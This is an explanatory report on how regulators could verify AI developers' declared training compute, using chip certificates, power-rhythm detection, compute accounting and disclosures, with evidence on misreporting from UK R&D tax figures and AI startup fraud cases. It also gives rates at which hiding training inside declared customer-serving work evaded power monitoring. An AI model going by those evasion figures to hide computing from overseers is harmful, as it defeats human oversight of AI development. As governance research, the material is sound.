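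Baker and colleagues describe how chips could also sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. A limited version exists as open-source software. To rule out missing runs, the chip would also have to prevent its owner from deleting certificates or not making them, and Baker and colleagues only outline how to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute has used related security features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, but the pilot tested a model's behaviour and did not verify its training compute.

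Scale and security are both obstacles. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the available versions did not support jobs that use many chips together, as every large training run does. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would, so newer chips may already support them. On security, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

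A secure counter inside the chip would give the most direct evidence of training compute. The H100 already counts its operations, but those counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip to track how much computing it is authorised to do. The blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034, so new developers can't plan on using such a counter.

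### Power meters and network taps

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can measure them from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In April, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raised false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since given a first answer, using a method that tracks the power rhythm even as it gradually speeds up or slows down.

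On simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as serving customers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings per second. One of the eight ways tested to hide the training worked in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way. In small-scale tests, hiding the training also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

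These results are promising for such a simple meter, though a real building may be harder to monitor than a simulated one. The method also detects only that training took place, so a regulator could use it to question a developer that claims to have trained nothing, but not to tell a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 2 × 10^25.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to check amounts, which they call compute accounting. A verifier uses sensors to count the hours a cluster's chips were active. It then works out how many of those hours the declared training can explain:

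chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best plausible utilisation)

Suppose the developer with 4,000 chips ran them at 40% utilisation and truthfully declares all its compute, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the verifier assumes that a good team could have achieved 50%. At that rate, the declared run accounts for about 5.4 million of the 6.72 million chip-hours. The other 1.3 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A new team that managed only 25% utilisation would be unable to account for half of its hours. The method therefore disadvantages inexperienced developers most, and they would need their own utilisation measurements to defend themselves.

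Sensors closer to the chip could tell the verifier more about what the chip was doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in one of Nvidia's H200 systems, including some with training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that chips send to each other, so that a verifier could compare it with the declared job. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips, and the verifier couldn't use encrypted traffic without the key. Small error margins might require a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices worldwide.

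### Looking for runs nobody declared

Sensors help only in buildings the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is likely an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the developer with 4,000 chips needs only 5.6 megawatts, so a search limited to sites above 10 megawatts could miss it, even though its run comes close to the EU threshold. A search that included all the smaller sites would need the cooperation of electricity companies, and would also turn up hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses with similarly steady power use.

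*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes exempting small data centres, those with hundreds or a few thousand AI chips, as highly desirable. But it warns that this may not be possible, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips and it is getting easier to train one model across several sites.

Inspections, satellite images and data centre suppliers' records could help find hidden sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats all three as supplements to stronger methods. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also keep a map of known large clusters and their owners, and require identity checks on big cloud customers. They consider satellite monitoring and similar measures a last resort because these are intrusive. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other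 governments' help with most of these measures.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, concludes that cloud providers could probably detect when developers among their customers split or modify their work to avoid regulation.

People may also report a hidden run. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as one of the few methods that need no new technology, and the EU's whistleblower protection already covers breaches of the AI Act. But the method works best when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A new developer such as Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs may have only a dozen employees. In a team that small, each person may own a valuable stake in the company, and a whistleblower would find it hard to stay anonymous.

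### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A more recent proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), would make developers account for all of their computing, not just one run. Lifland wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He wants the leading AI companies to slow down and to be able to prove to each other that they are doing so. An auditor would have to verify that the computing it can see matches the company's description and that the company has no other computing. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

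*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs every job with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also records the code and datasets, and for jobs that run a finished model, the model and the number of tokens. It converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.

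AI software and human reviewers then classify the jobs by purpose, mainly by whether they help make AI more capable. The company also estimates how long its chips sat idle. In one example, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, 21% to serving customers and 4% to detecting misuse, while 7% is idle. The 21% for customers includes 2 percentage points used to produce material that the company later trains on.

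The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an error estimate. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects it classified as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders can judge whether it classified them fairly. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen think this basic version is too weak for a company with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They present this estimate as an argument about a design, not the result of a completed audit. It would be unwise to treat it as a known accuracy until an auditor has tried the method on a real company and someone has tried to fool it.

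Even 6% would be a lot for a large laboratory. If it means 6% of all computing, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could leave 60,000 unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold, in about seven weeks. At a firm with 4,000 chips, 6% would be 240 chips, which would need more than three years to reach the EU's lower threshold. The proposal is for large laboratories, but a 6% error would be less worrying at a small one.

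A new firm could not submit its disclosure to a regulator as a training-compute figure. The disclosure counts GPU-hours, so the firm would still have to adjust for utilisation to calculate training compute. The disclosure also groups failed experiments with other research, while the EU excludes failed experiments from a model's total. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by publishing the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, but an independent laboratory without customers doesn't have to publish a framework.

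### What a small firm could supply now

A firm that rents its chips could use the simplest parts of these methods. Suppose a startup rents 256 H100s for 30 days, uses 184,320 GPU-hours and pays about $369,000. At 40% utilisation, those GPU-hours provide 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 4.4 trillion tokens. The costs below assume $2 per GPU-hour, $20 per terabyte of storage per month and $150 per hour for an outside engineer.

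| What the startup supplies | Approximate extra cost | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every job, with GPU-hours and purpose | Staff time | Which jobs the declared total includes |
| Measured utilisation and training logs | Staff time | The step from GPU-hours to FLOP |
| Signed reports from the rented chips | Little, if the provider offers the feature | The type of chip |
| 1,000 checkpoints with fingerprints, for one month | $2,800 | The order and length of the training |
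| Repetition of nine random segments | $3,300 for the chips | Whether the training took place as recorded |
| An outside engineer for two weeks | $12,000 | An independent result |

The total is about $18,000 plus staff time, or 5% of the computing bill, and most of it pays for the engineer. A larger run would raise the cost of the chips much more than the cost of the engineer, so the percentage would fall. To protect its secrets, the startup could let the engineer work inside its rented account and take away only the results. The engineer would then have to make sure the startup hadn't altered the software there.

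A 5% cost is hard to justify if nobody asks for the evidence. A run of this size is about 40 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a log and the provider's usage records would normally be enough. Repetition makes more sense for a firm that is near a threshold or seeking a large grant based on what it says it has already trained.

The firm has to decide before training begins which records to keep. It can write a summary afterwards, but it can't recover checkpoints it never saved, and fingerprints made after the run are weaker evidence because the firm had time to change the records. It could at least save a few checkpoints, the list of data batches and the exact code version, which costs very little.

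A startup can't prove in a similar way that it has no other runs. But it can give an auditor a list of its compute providers, allow the auditor to contact them, and sign a statement that the list is complete. The list should also include any chips the startup owns and any free computing it receives from an investor.

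## How often are such figures wrong, and what deters misreporting?

Measuring how often AI developers misreport their training compute would require checking a random sample of declarations against usage records. Few declarations exist so far, because most American rules don't require developers to report a figure and the EU could not enforce its rules until August 2026. Public arguments about misreporting therefore rest mostly on firms' incentives.

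The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), measures how often companies misstate their research and development spending, which is a similar self-reported figure. Companies get tax relief on this spending, and those that owe little tax can receive some of the relief as cash. Each company calculates its own spending, and HMRC later checks a sample of the claims.

### Research spending declared to the UK tax authority

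Error and fraud made up 6.4% of R&D tax relief in 2023–24, or £493 million, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026*. The rate was 11.1% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.2% in the research and development expenditure credit (RDEC), which large companies and some smaller ones used. HMRC found higher rates in earlier years. East Midlands Business Link's *HMRC gets tougher on R&D claims* and the economics blog haskelecon (2026) report its results for 2020–21, and BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* and Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) report those for 2022–23.

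| Year | Scheme for small and medium-sized companies | RDEC | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 24.4% | 3.6% | 16.7% |
| 2022–23 | 14.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

For smaller companies, HMRC investigates a random sample of claims. Investigating only suspicious claims would presumably produce a much higher error rate. For large businesses, HMRC sorted the claims into groups, drew a random sample from each, and had experienced caseworkers do a desk review. It used this method for the first time in its latest accounts, having previously relied on assumptions. A desk review may find fewer errors than a full investigation, so the true gap between small and large companies could be narrower than the published one.

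The sample for the smaller companies leaves a lot of uncertainty. HMRC's 95% confidence interval runs from 7.4% to 15.5%. This includes the previous year's 14.7%, and HMRC says the change between the two years is not statistically significant. The 2020–21 rate of 24.4% is far above the interval, so the longer fall is probably real.

For 2024–25 and 2025–26, when a merged scheme was replacing the old ones, HMRC has also projected rates of 11.0% for small and medium-sized companies and 1.3% for large ones. These figures separate companies by size more cleanly than the old schemes did, but they are illustrative, and HMRC will replace them once it has checked enough claims.

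Since August 2023, every claimant has had to fill in an Additional Information Form with technical and financial details, according to Cooper Parry's *HMRC ANNUAL REPORT 2024-25*. HMRC credits the form with part of the fall. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* adds a requirement to notify HMRC of some claims in advance. But HMRC also increased its staff for checking these claims from 100 in 2021–22 to more than 500 in 2024–25, and the government changed the rates of relief. The overall rate dropped from 17.6% in 2021–22 to 9.9% in 2022–23, before the form was introduced. The form may still have affected some claims for 2022–23, because companies can claim after a year has ended. These figures don't show how much the form achieved on its own, so a grant office that copied it without hiring the inspectors shouldn't expect the same improvement.

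The losses are still large enough that the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts.

### What the tax figures can say about AI developers

The 11.1% is a share of money, so it doesn't mean that 11.1% of companies made a false claim. Suppose ten companies each claim £100,000. The error rate is 10% if one of them did no research and the other nine claims are correct, but it is also 10% if all ten claimed £10,000 too much.

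HMRC's random checks of R&D tax credit claims for 2020–21 suggest that small errors were very common. According to haskelecon, about half of all claims contained at least one mistake or breach, while HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of claims, worth less than 5% of the total value. NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* reports that in a random sample HMRC described in a budget document, almost one in three claims failed completely because no qualifying research had taken place. Claims prepared with a specialist adviser were slightly worse than the rest. Companies with weak claims may be more likely to hire an adviser, but a startup can't assume that an expert's help makes its figure correct.

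An AI developer's declarations could be more or less accurate than claims for research tax relief. They could be more accurate because a provider's computer can count GPU-hours, whereas deciding whether a project counts as research takes judgement. They could be less accurate because a developer near a regulatory threshold gains by declaring too little, while a company claiming tax relief gains only by declaring too much. HMRC's inspectors look for inflated costs and would have little reason to notice missing ones.

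The two kinds of declaration also overlap, because companies can now include data and cloud computing in their claims. If a startup rents chips for £1 million, uses a fifth of them to serve customers and treats the whole bill as research, it will probably overstate its research costs by £200,000. The same mistake would inflate its development expenditure under a law such as the FRONTIER Act.

The rate for small companies may not apply to a firm like Ineffable Intelligence, which had $1.1 billion and little operating history. It can afford better accountants than most small companies, but it has had less time than a large company to build reliable records.

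### Startups accused of misleading investors

HMRC's checks provide little evidence about deliberate lies, because HMRC finds signs of fraud in only a small share of claims. Criminal and civil cases provide more detail. The four companies below all sold AI products, but none was known for training very large models, and none of the cases concerns a compute figure.

| Company | Claim | Figure found or alleged | How doubts arose | Outcome so far |
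|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joonko | Average bank balance of over $5 million | Millions of dollars less | An investor asked for bank statements | Former chief executive pleaded guilty in September 2026 |
| Nate | Full automation, apart from unusual cases | Effectively 0% | No public explanation from prosecutors | Prosecutors charged the founder in April 2025 |
| Builder.ai | Expected sales of $220 million in 2024 | About $50 million | New due diligence, then an independent auditor | Insolvent in May 2025; founder denies misreporting |
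| GameOn | Tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue | Never more than $500,000 | The board questioned its accounts and cash | Criminal trial set for September 2027 |

Joonko sold software for recruiting staff from diverse backgrounds, and raised about $27 million in 2021 and 2022. It claimed to have more than 100 clients, according to CTech's *SEC charges Joonko founder Ilit Raz with $21 million fraud*. In June 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud* that an investor became suspicious in 2023 and asked for records. It alleged that Raz, the founder, replied with a forged bank statement and, within a week, sent purchase orders with forged signatures. Archer (2026) reported in *Ex-CEO Of AI Recruitment Co. Cops To $27M Investor Fraud* that Raz has since pleaded guilty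 to defrauding investors with forged financial documents and lies about customers.

The case against Nate is still an allegation. The company raised more than $40 million for an app that was supposed to complete online purchases by itself. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. It also alleges that the founder, Albert Saniger, repeated the claim of automation to investors during their due diligence. If contractors were making the purchases, an investor who tested the app would still have seen them completed.

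Builder.ai, a London company whose platform let businesses create their own apps, is harder to classify. Sun's *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors* reports that the company gave lenders the $220 million projection when it sought an emergency loan. That forecast could have been badly wrong without being dishonest, but the company's original figure for 2023 is more troubling because that year was over. DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse* reports that Builder.ai cut its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million, and that some customers had left recorded sales unpaid for very long periods.

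The board's first new check, in December 2024, put sales for the year at close to $100 million, but the independent auditor found that they were half that. The lenders then seized about $37 million from the company's bank accounts. According to the news site NeuronFeed, US prosecutors demanded the company's records, but the status of their investigation is unclear, and both the company and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, have denied misreporting. Duggal also faces separate allegations in India that he received laundered money (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India*).

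GameOn made chatbots and raised more than $60 million. The SEC alleges in *Alexander C. Beckman and Valerie H. Lau* (2025) that GameOn's chief executive, Alexander Beckman, used forged bank statements and a fake audit report with the logo of a major accounting firm. One statement showed $13 million in an account that held $25.93, according to PYMNTS's *FBI*. The defendants have discussed guilty pleas with prosecutors, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al, 25-CR-00012 RFL* lists a jury trial for 13 September 2027.

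Founders of two companies outside AI have pleaded guilty in similar cases. Kalder, which ran customer loyalty programmes, claimed $1.2 million in annual recurring revenue that it didn't have. Its founder received 25 months in prison, according to Hindustan Times' *Top executive who featured in Forbes 30 Under 30 jailed in US*. A co-founder of the financial company Aspiration said it had $250 million in available cash when it had less than $1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) put his victims' losses at $248 million or more. His case is the closest of these to a false declaration of capital.

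None of this gives an error rate. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) counts 51 AI-related class actions by investors in the United States over five years, most of which included claims that a company had exaggerated its AI. But the number of honest companies is unknown, and some of the lawsuits may fail. The known cases are also a biased sample of the companies that lied. Builder.ai's board looked more closely because Duggal asked for more money, and Joonko's investor grew suspicious about the company's performance. If a startup lies about its revenue and then succeeds, its real revenue may reach the false figure before anyone asks for a bank statement.

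### Which checks catch which errors

A false figure can result from a mistake, a generous definition, or a lie, and a check that works well against one can be useless against another.

| Cause | Example | Check that should catch it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A startup counts all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters instead of the active ones | Recalculating the figure from the records | Confirming that each document is genuine |
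| Generous definition | A startup reports signed contracts as recurring revenue | Asking what the figure includes and over which dates | Checking the arithmetic |
| Fraud by the firm alone | A founder forges a bank statement | Getting the statement from the bank | Reading the firm's own copy |
| Fraud with a partner | Two firms exchange inflated invoices | Tracing payments in both directions and proof of delivery | Asking the partner |

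Misreporting through generous definitions is probably the hardest kind to punish, because every number behind the figure can be true. CoreWeave's £1 billion investment in the UK, for example, could have meant several things without any document being forged. A regulator can prevent much of this by defining the figure in advance and asking developers to report its components.

The GameOn case shows how far someone may go to defeat a document check. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Beckman used the names of at least seven real people without permission, including GameOn's finance chief and two bank employees, and fabricated two audit reports. He also allegedly created email accounts in the names of bankers and consultants and used them to answer the board's questions. His wife, the lawyer Valerie Lau, is accused of emailing a counterfeit statement to an employee of the bank. It eventually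 reached a board member through that employee, so the board member could reasonably have thought it came from the bank's records.

A careful checker would look up the bank's or auditor's contact details independently and ask for a statement produced directly from the bank's system. The same precaution applies to a compute provider, because if the startup supplies the account manager's email address, the person who confirms the GPU-hours may work for the startup.

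Kalder's founder kept one set of accurate figures, which an outside accounting firm had prepared, and another set for investors. A call to the firm, with the founder's permission, would have been a simpler check for investors and could have exposed the difference.

Calling the other company doesn't help if it is part of the fraud. In January 2026, the SEC accused two former executives of the data company Near Intelligence of exchanging inflated invoices with the head of Near's largest client. The invoices accounted for at least $37.3 million of improperly reported revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Charges Ex-Near Intelligence CEO for Alleged Fraud* (2026). Builder.ai and the Indian media company VerSe have been accused of something similar. Their invoices to each other nearly cancelled out, according to Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through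 Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. VerSe calls the allegations baseless and says it never recorded or paid for services it didn't receive.

A young AI developer and an affiliated compute provider could each bill the other $10 million for computing that neither supplied. Their bank records would match the invoices, so the provider's usage logs and electricity bills would be better evidence of whether any computing was supplied.

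### When does a false claim pay?

Suppose a firm can gain $2 million in grants by making a false claim. If the funder catches it, the firm must repay the $2 million and pay a fine of $3 million. If the chance of detection is *p*, the firm can expect to gain:

(1 − *p*) × $2 million − *p* × $3 million

A firm that is caught repays the gain, so its net loss is only the fine. In this example, a firm that cares only about money would cheat if it thought its chance of being caught was below 40%. In general, cheating is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine.

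| Fine in addition to repayment | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $1 million | 67% |
| $3 million | 40% |
| $8 million | 20% |
| $18 million | 10% |

If a firm caught cheating only has to repay the money, it can expect to gain by cheating unless it is certain to be caught. It also gains if the funder acts too late. In a 2025 case, a small British company kept more than £335,000 of research tax credits to which it wasn't entitled because HMRC had missed a two-year deadline for questioning the claim, according to TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?*.

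A funder can raise the chance of detection fairly cheaply. Suppose it makes 100 awards of $2 million, and an audit costs $20,000 and exposes four out of five false claims. To reach a 40% chance of detection, it has to audit a random half of the firms, which costs $1 million, or 0.5% of the $200 million awarded. With a fine of $8 million, it would need to audit only a quarter of the firms.

Higher fines, though apparently the cheaper option, also fall on honest firms that an inspector wrongly accuses. If inspectors wrongly accused 2% of honest firms, an honest firm's expected loss under the $3 million fine would be $100,000, counting both the fine and the repayment of money it deserved. The risk is real, because tribunals have found that HMRC rejected some legitimate claims. In 2024 a parliamentary committee said that HMRC's programme did too little to distinguish serious fraud from honest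 mistakes. Fines also do little to prevent errors that a firm doesn't know it is making. A clear form and a chance to correct the figure without penalty would probably work better for those errors.

A fine also has little effect on a firm that can't pay it. Suppose a startup with $1 million of its own obtains $2 million through a false claim and spends that $2 million on a training run that is worth what it cost. If the funder catches it, the startup can lose its remaining $1 million and go bankrupt, but it has already used $2 million of computing. Counting only these sums, it comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught, unless the funder can seize the model.

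Paying in instalments reduces the problem. If the funder pays $500,000 first and checks the claim before paying the rest, a startup that is caught has gained $500,000 and loses $1 million. Cheating is then profitable only if the chance of detection is below 80%. That threshold is still high, and reimbursing bills the firm has already paid, as Canada does, puts less public money at risk.

Courts can also punish the people responsible. Kalder's founder raised about $7 million, and the court ordered her to pay roughly $6.7 million in forfeiture and the same again in restitution. If she paid both in full, she would pay about twice what she raised, so the fraud would have been profitable on average if the chance of detection was below about 50%. Prison changes that calculation because a bankrupt founder can still be imprisoned. Joonko was bankrupt by the time prosecutors charged Raz, who faced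 up to 20 years on each of two counts.

### Large firms and small ones

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that a company would be very unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of eventually getting caught. The article discusses incentives but gives no rate of misreporting.

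When the gain is small, the risk of exposure can be enough to deter a large developer from misreporting. Suppose it could save $2 million in compliance costs by hiding a run, but would lose $500 million in contracts and investment if exposed. Hiding the run would pay only if the chance of detection was below 0.4%. HMRC's lower error rate for large companies is consistent with this, though it may have more to do with good tax departments than with fear of exposure.

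But a large developer may have more than $2 million to gain. If reporting a model would delay its release by several months, and the delay would cost $200 million, cheating would be profitable whenever the chance of detection was below 29%. Existing methods for finding undeclared runs don't guarantee even a 29% chance. Size alone doesn't stop people from lying, as Aspiration's false claim of $250 million shows. And a large firm near a threshold may not need to lie if it can choose a favourable estimate of its chips' utilisation and defend it as reasonable. Transformer's argument is strong against a completely invented figure but much weaker against one that is 20% too low.

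A small firm has more reason to cheat than a large one. It has little reputation to protect, and if it will run out of money in three months without a grant, it will worry less about being caught a year later. But it doesn't follow that most small firms cheat. HMRC found few signs of fraud even in a scheme where half of the claims contained an error, so a regulator would usually be wrong to treat a small firm's incorrect figure as a lie.

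New AI developers can combine the weaknesses of both groups. They may have a billion dollars to spend, much to gain from an early release, and a finance team of two or three people. Their investors can lose a lot of money if a false figure comes to light, which gives those investors good reason to insist on checks that the law doesn't require.

### Employees who know the truth

Employees and contractors often know about a false figure long before an auditor does. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that former Builder.ai employees had accused the company of inflating its sales by more than 20% on several occasions. Its new chief executive said at the time that customer discounts might explain the discrepancies. The restated accounts later showed a much larger gap than the employees had described, but their warning was still useful because they had correctly identified sales as the misstated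 figure.

A founder can make such reports less likely by limiting who sees the evidence. According to prosecutors, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing Nate's automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. Most employees didn't know the truth, although hundreds of contractors were doing the work by hand. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent would be hiding the chips' usage records from everyone but a few engineers. If the finance chief can't see those records, an auditor should ask why.

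Even a few potential whistleblowers can deter a false claim that audits alone would not. Suppose audits have a 20% chance of detecting a false $2 million claim, which is too low for the $3 million fine to deter it. Three employees also know the claim is false, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that the audit misses it and all three stay silent is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%. The chance of detection is therefore about 42%, just enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. In practice the three would influence each other, and if they all own shares in the company, each one's chance of reporting may be much lower than 10%.

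## What happens when the easier rules for new firms end?

Easier rules for new or small firms can end on a fixed date, when a firm reaches a certain age, when it grows past a size threshold, or when its first accounts become available. A young AI developer can know the first two dates years in advance. A size threshold is harder to plan for because the developer may cross it in the middle of a busy year, with only its own unaudited figures to judge by.

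### Four ways an easier rule can end

Under the 2025 call for Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, ISED reimburses up to half of a recipient's foreign computing costs until 31 March 2027, and none after that. The rule applies to recipients of any age. A startup that rents $100,000 of eligible computing a month from a foreign data centre could get back $50,000 for March and nothing for April, so it has a reason to pay for a whole year in March. The guide excludes prepayment only for services after the funding agreement ends, so officials might have to decide whether the startup incurred the whole cost in March or part of it each month. Agreements under the fund's newer terms may not contain the same date.

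The United States limits how long some companies that sell shares to the public can use easier rules. A 2012 law created the "emerging growth company", a status with lighter reporting duties meant to encourage companies to list, according to Deloitte's *Emerging Growth Companies*. A company can qualify if its revenue was below $1.235 billion in its last completed financial year. The status ends at the earliest of four events listed in Mondaq's *Emerging Growth Company Transition and Compliance After Loss of Status*.

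| Event | Date the status ends |
|---|---|
| Five years pass after the company's first registered sale of ordinary shares | Last day of the financial year following the fifth anniversary |
| Annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion | Last day of that financial year |
| The company issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years | The day it passes that amount |
| The company becomes a "large accelerated filer", a class for listed companies with a high market value | The day it enters the class |

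The five years run from the first share sale, so a company's age doesn't matter. If a company first sells shares in June 2027 and closes its books each December, it can keep the status until 31 December 2032 at the latest. Avoiding a conventional listing doesn't necessarily delay the start of the five years. According to the accounting firm PwC, registered shares issued in a merger or an employee plan can also count as the first sale.

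Few of the best-funded AI developers would get the full five years. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was almost four times the limit, so it was already too large to qualify when it filed to go public. A laboratory like Ineffable Intelligence, with little or no revenue and a valuation of $5.1 billion, could qualify at first but would probably lose the status because of its market value. The debt limit is easier to stay under, since a developer could borrow $1.2 billion through convertible notes without exceeding it.

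The same law's revenue test is a size threshold. A company that uses calendar years and passes $1.235 billion in revenue on 31 October keeps the status until 31 December. Under California's SB 53, a developer that passed $500 million on the same day would count as a large developer from 1 January. The FRONTIER Act would be faster, because it would test the developer again on 1 November.

Losing the status can bring new duties with no notice period. In an example from the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024), a company becomes a large accelerated filer on 31 December 2023, and its annual report for 2023 should already include an auditor's report on its internal financial controls. The company therefore has to prepare for the stricter rule while the easier one still applies. But a company that outgrows the revenue limit while preparing to list can keep the benefits until it lists or for a year, whichever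 comes first.

In the UK, the longer filing deadline and the one-year version of the audit exemption test apply only to a new company's first accounts. In Canada, by contrast, applying for computing funding gets easier as a firm ages, because it cannot complete its application until it has two annual financial statements.

### A timeline under the FRONTIER Act

Sample AI is an invented company that starts on 1 January 2028 and spends $50 million a month on AI development. It sells very little at first and begins training a frontier model in its second year. The timeline assumes that Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027 exactly as Obernolte introduced it, though the final text may well be different. Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, but the full text was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case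 for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2029 | 20 | Total development spending reaches $1 billion |
| 1 September 2029 | 21 | Sample meets the spending test but not the revenue test |
| February 2030 | 26 | Total revenue passes $50 million |
| 1 March 2030 | 27 | Sample becomes a large frontier developer |
| 30 May 2030 | 29 | The 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register run out |

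The bill requires Sample to hire the auditor within 90 days, but sets no deadline for the audit. Once Sample receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. So the public might wait many months after 30 May for the first audit results.

Finding the auditor could take most of the 90 days. The auditor must have access to experts on the safety of frontier models, and neither Sample nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Sample would benefit from starting its search in September 2029, when only its low revenue keeps it out of the large tier.

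Registration is the most urgent of the three duties. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration. A firm that miscounts its revenue could therefore break the law by continuing to train its model after the deadline.

The bill doesn't require Sample to have audited accounts, but Sample's investors probably would. Suppose Sample closes its books every December and its auditor finishes four months later.

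| Date | Months covered by audited accounts | Months up to qualification that are still unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | 1–12 | 13–26 |
| 30 May 2030 | 1–24 | 25–26 |
| 30 April 2031 | 1–36 | None |

On the day it becomes a large developer, Sample has audited accounts for only $600 million of the $1.3 billion it has spent. By the deadline, the audited accounts cover $1.2 billion. That helps confirm the spending test, though someone still has to work out how much of the spending was for AI development as the bill defines it. The revenue test depends on revenue from February 2030, which an auditor won't finish examining until 14 months later.

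The spending figure leaves more room for error than the revenue figure. A revenue error of a few hundred thousand dollars could move the start of Sample's status by a month, but overstated spending would delay it only if more than about 23% of the costs didn't belong in the total. If Sample had wrongly counted a fifth of its costs as development, its true spending would be $40 million a month, and it would still have reached $1 billion by the end of month 25.

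Sample would also be slow to leave the large tier. If it stopped all AI development at the end of February 2030 and only sold its existing model, its spending over the previous 36 months would stay at or above $1 billion until the end of July 2031. It would leave the tier on 1 August, 17 months after it stopped development. If it later crossed the thresholds again, it might not get another 90 days, because under the bill they start when a developer "first qualifies".

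An official could raise the thresholds in the meantime, but the change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. An increase announced in January 2030 would come too late to spare Sample the May deadline. The revenue limit for emerging growth companies is more predictable, because the SEC must adjust it for inflation every five years. The last adjustment raised it from $1.07 billion to $1.235 billion in September 2022, Gibson Dunn reports, so the next is due in 2027.

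### Comparing the first accounts with earlier declarations

Reconciliation means comparing a firm's declared figures with the actual ones, then correcting any payment or legal status that depended on the declared figures. The two can differ without either being wrong if they cover different periods or types of cost, so the person comparing them has to adjust for this first.

Suppose a Canadian startup signs a funding agreement on 1 April 2027 and claims $1.06 million of computing costs for the rest of that year. Its accounts for all of 2027 later show computing costs of $1.3 million.

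| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing costs in the 2027 accounts | $1,300,000 |
| Subtract January to March, before the agreement | −$250,000 |
| Subtract support plans and data transfer, which the fund doesn't cover | −$90,000 |
| Eligible costs according to the accounts | $960,000 |
| Costs the startup claimed | $1,060,000 |
| Unexplained difference | $100,000 |

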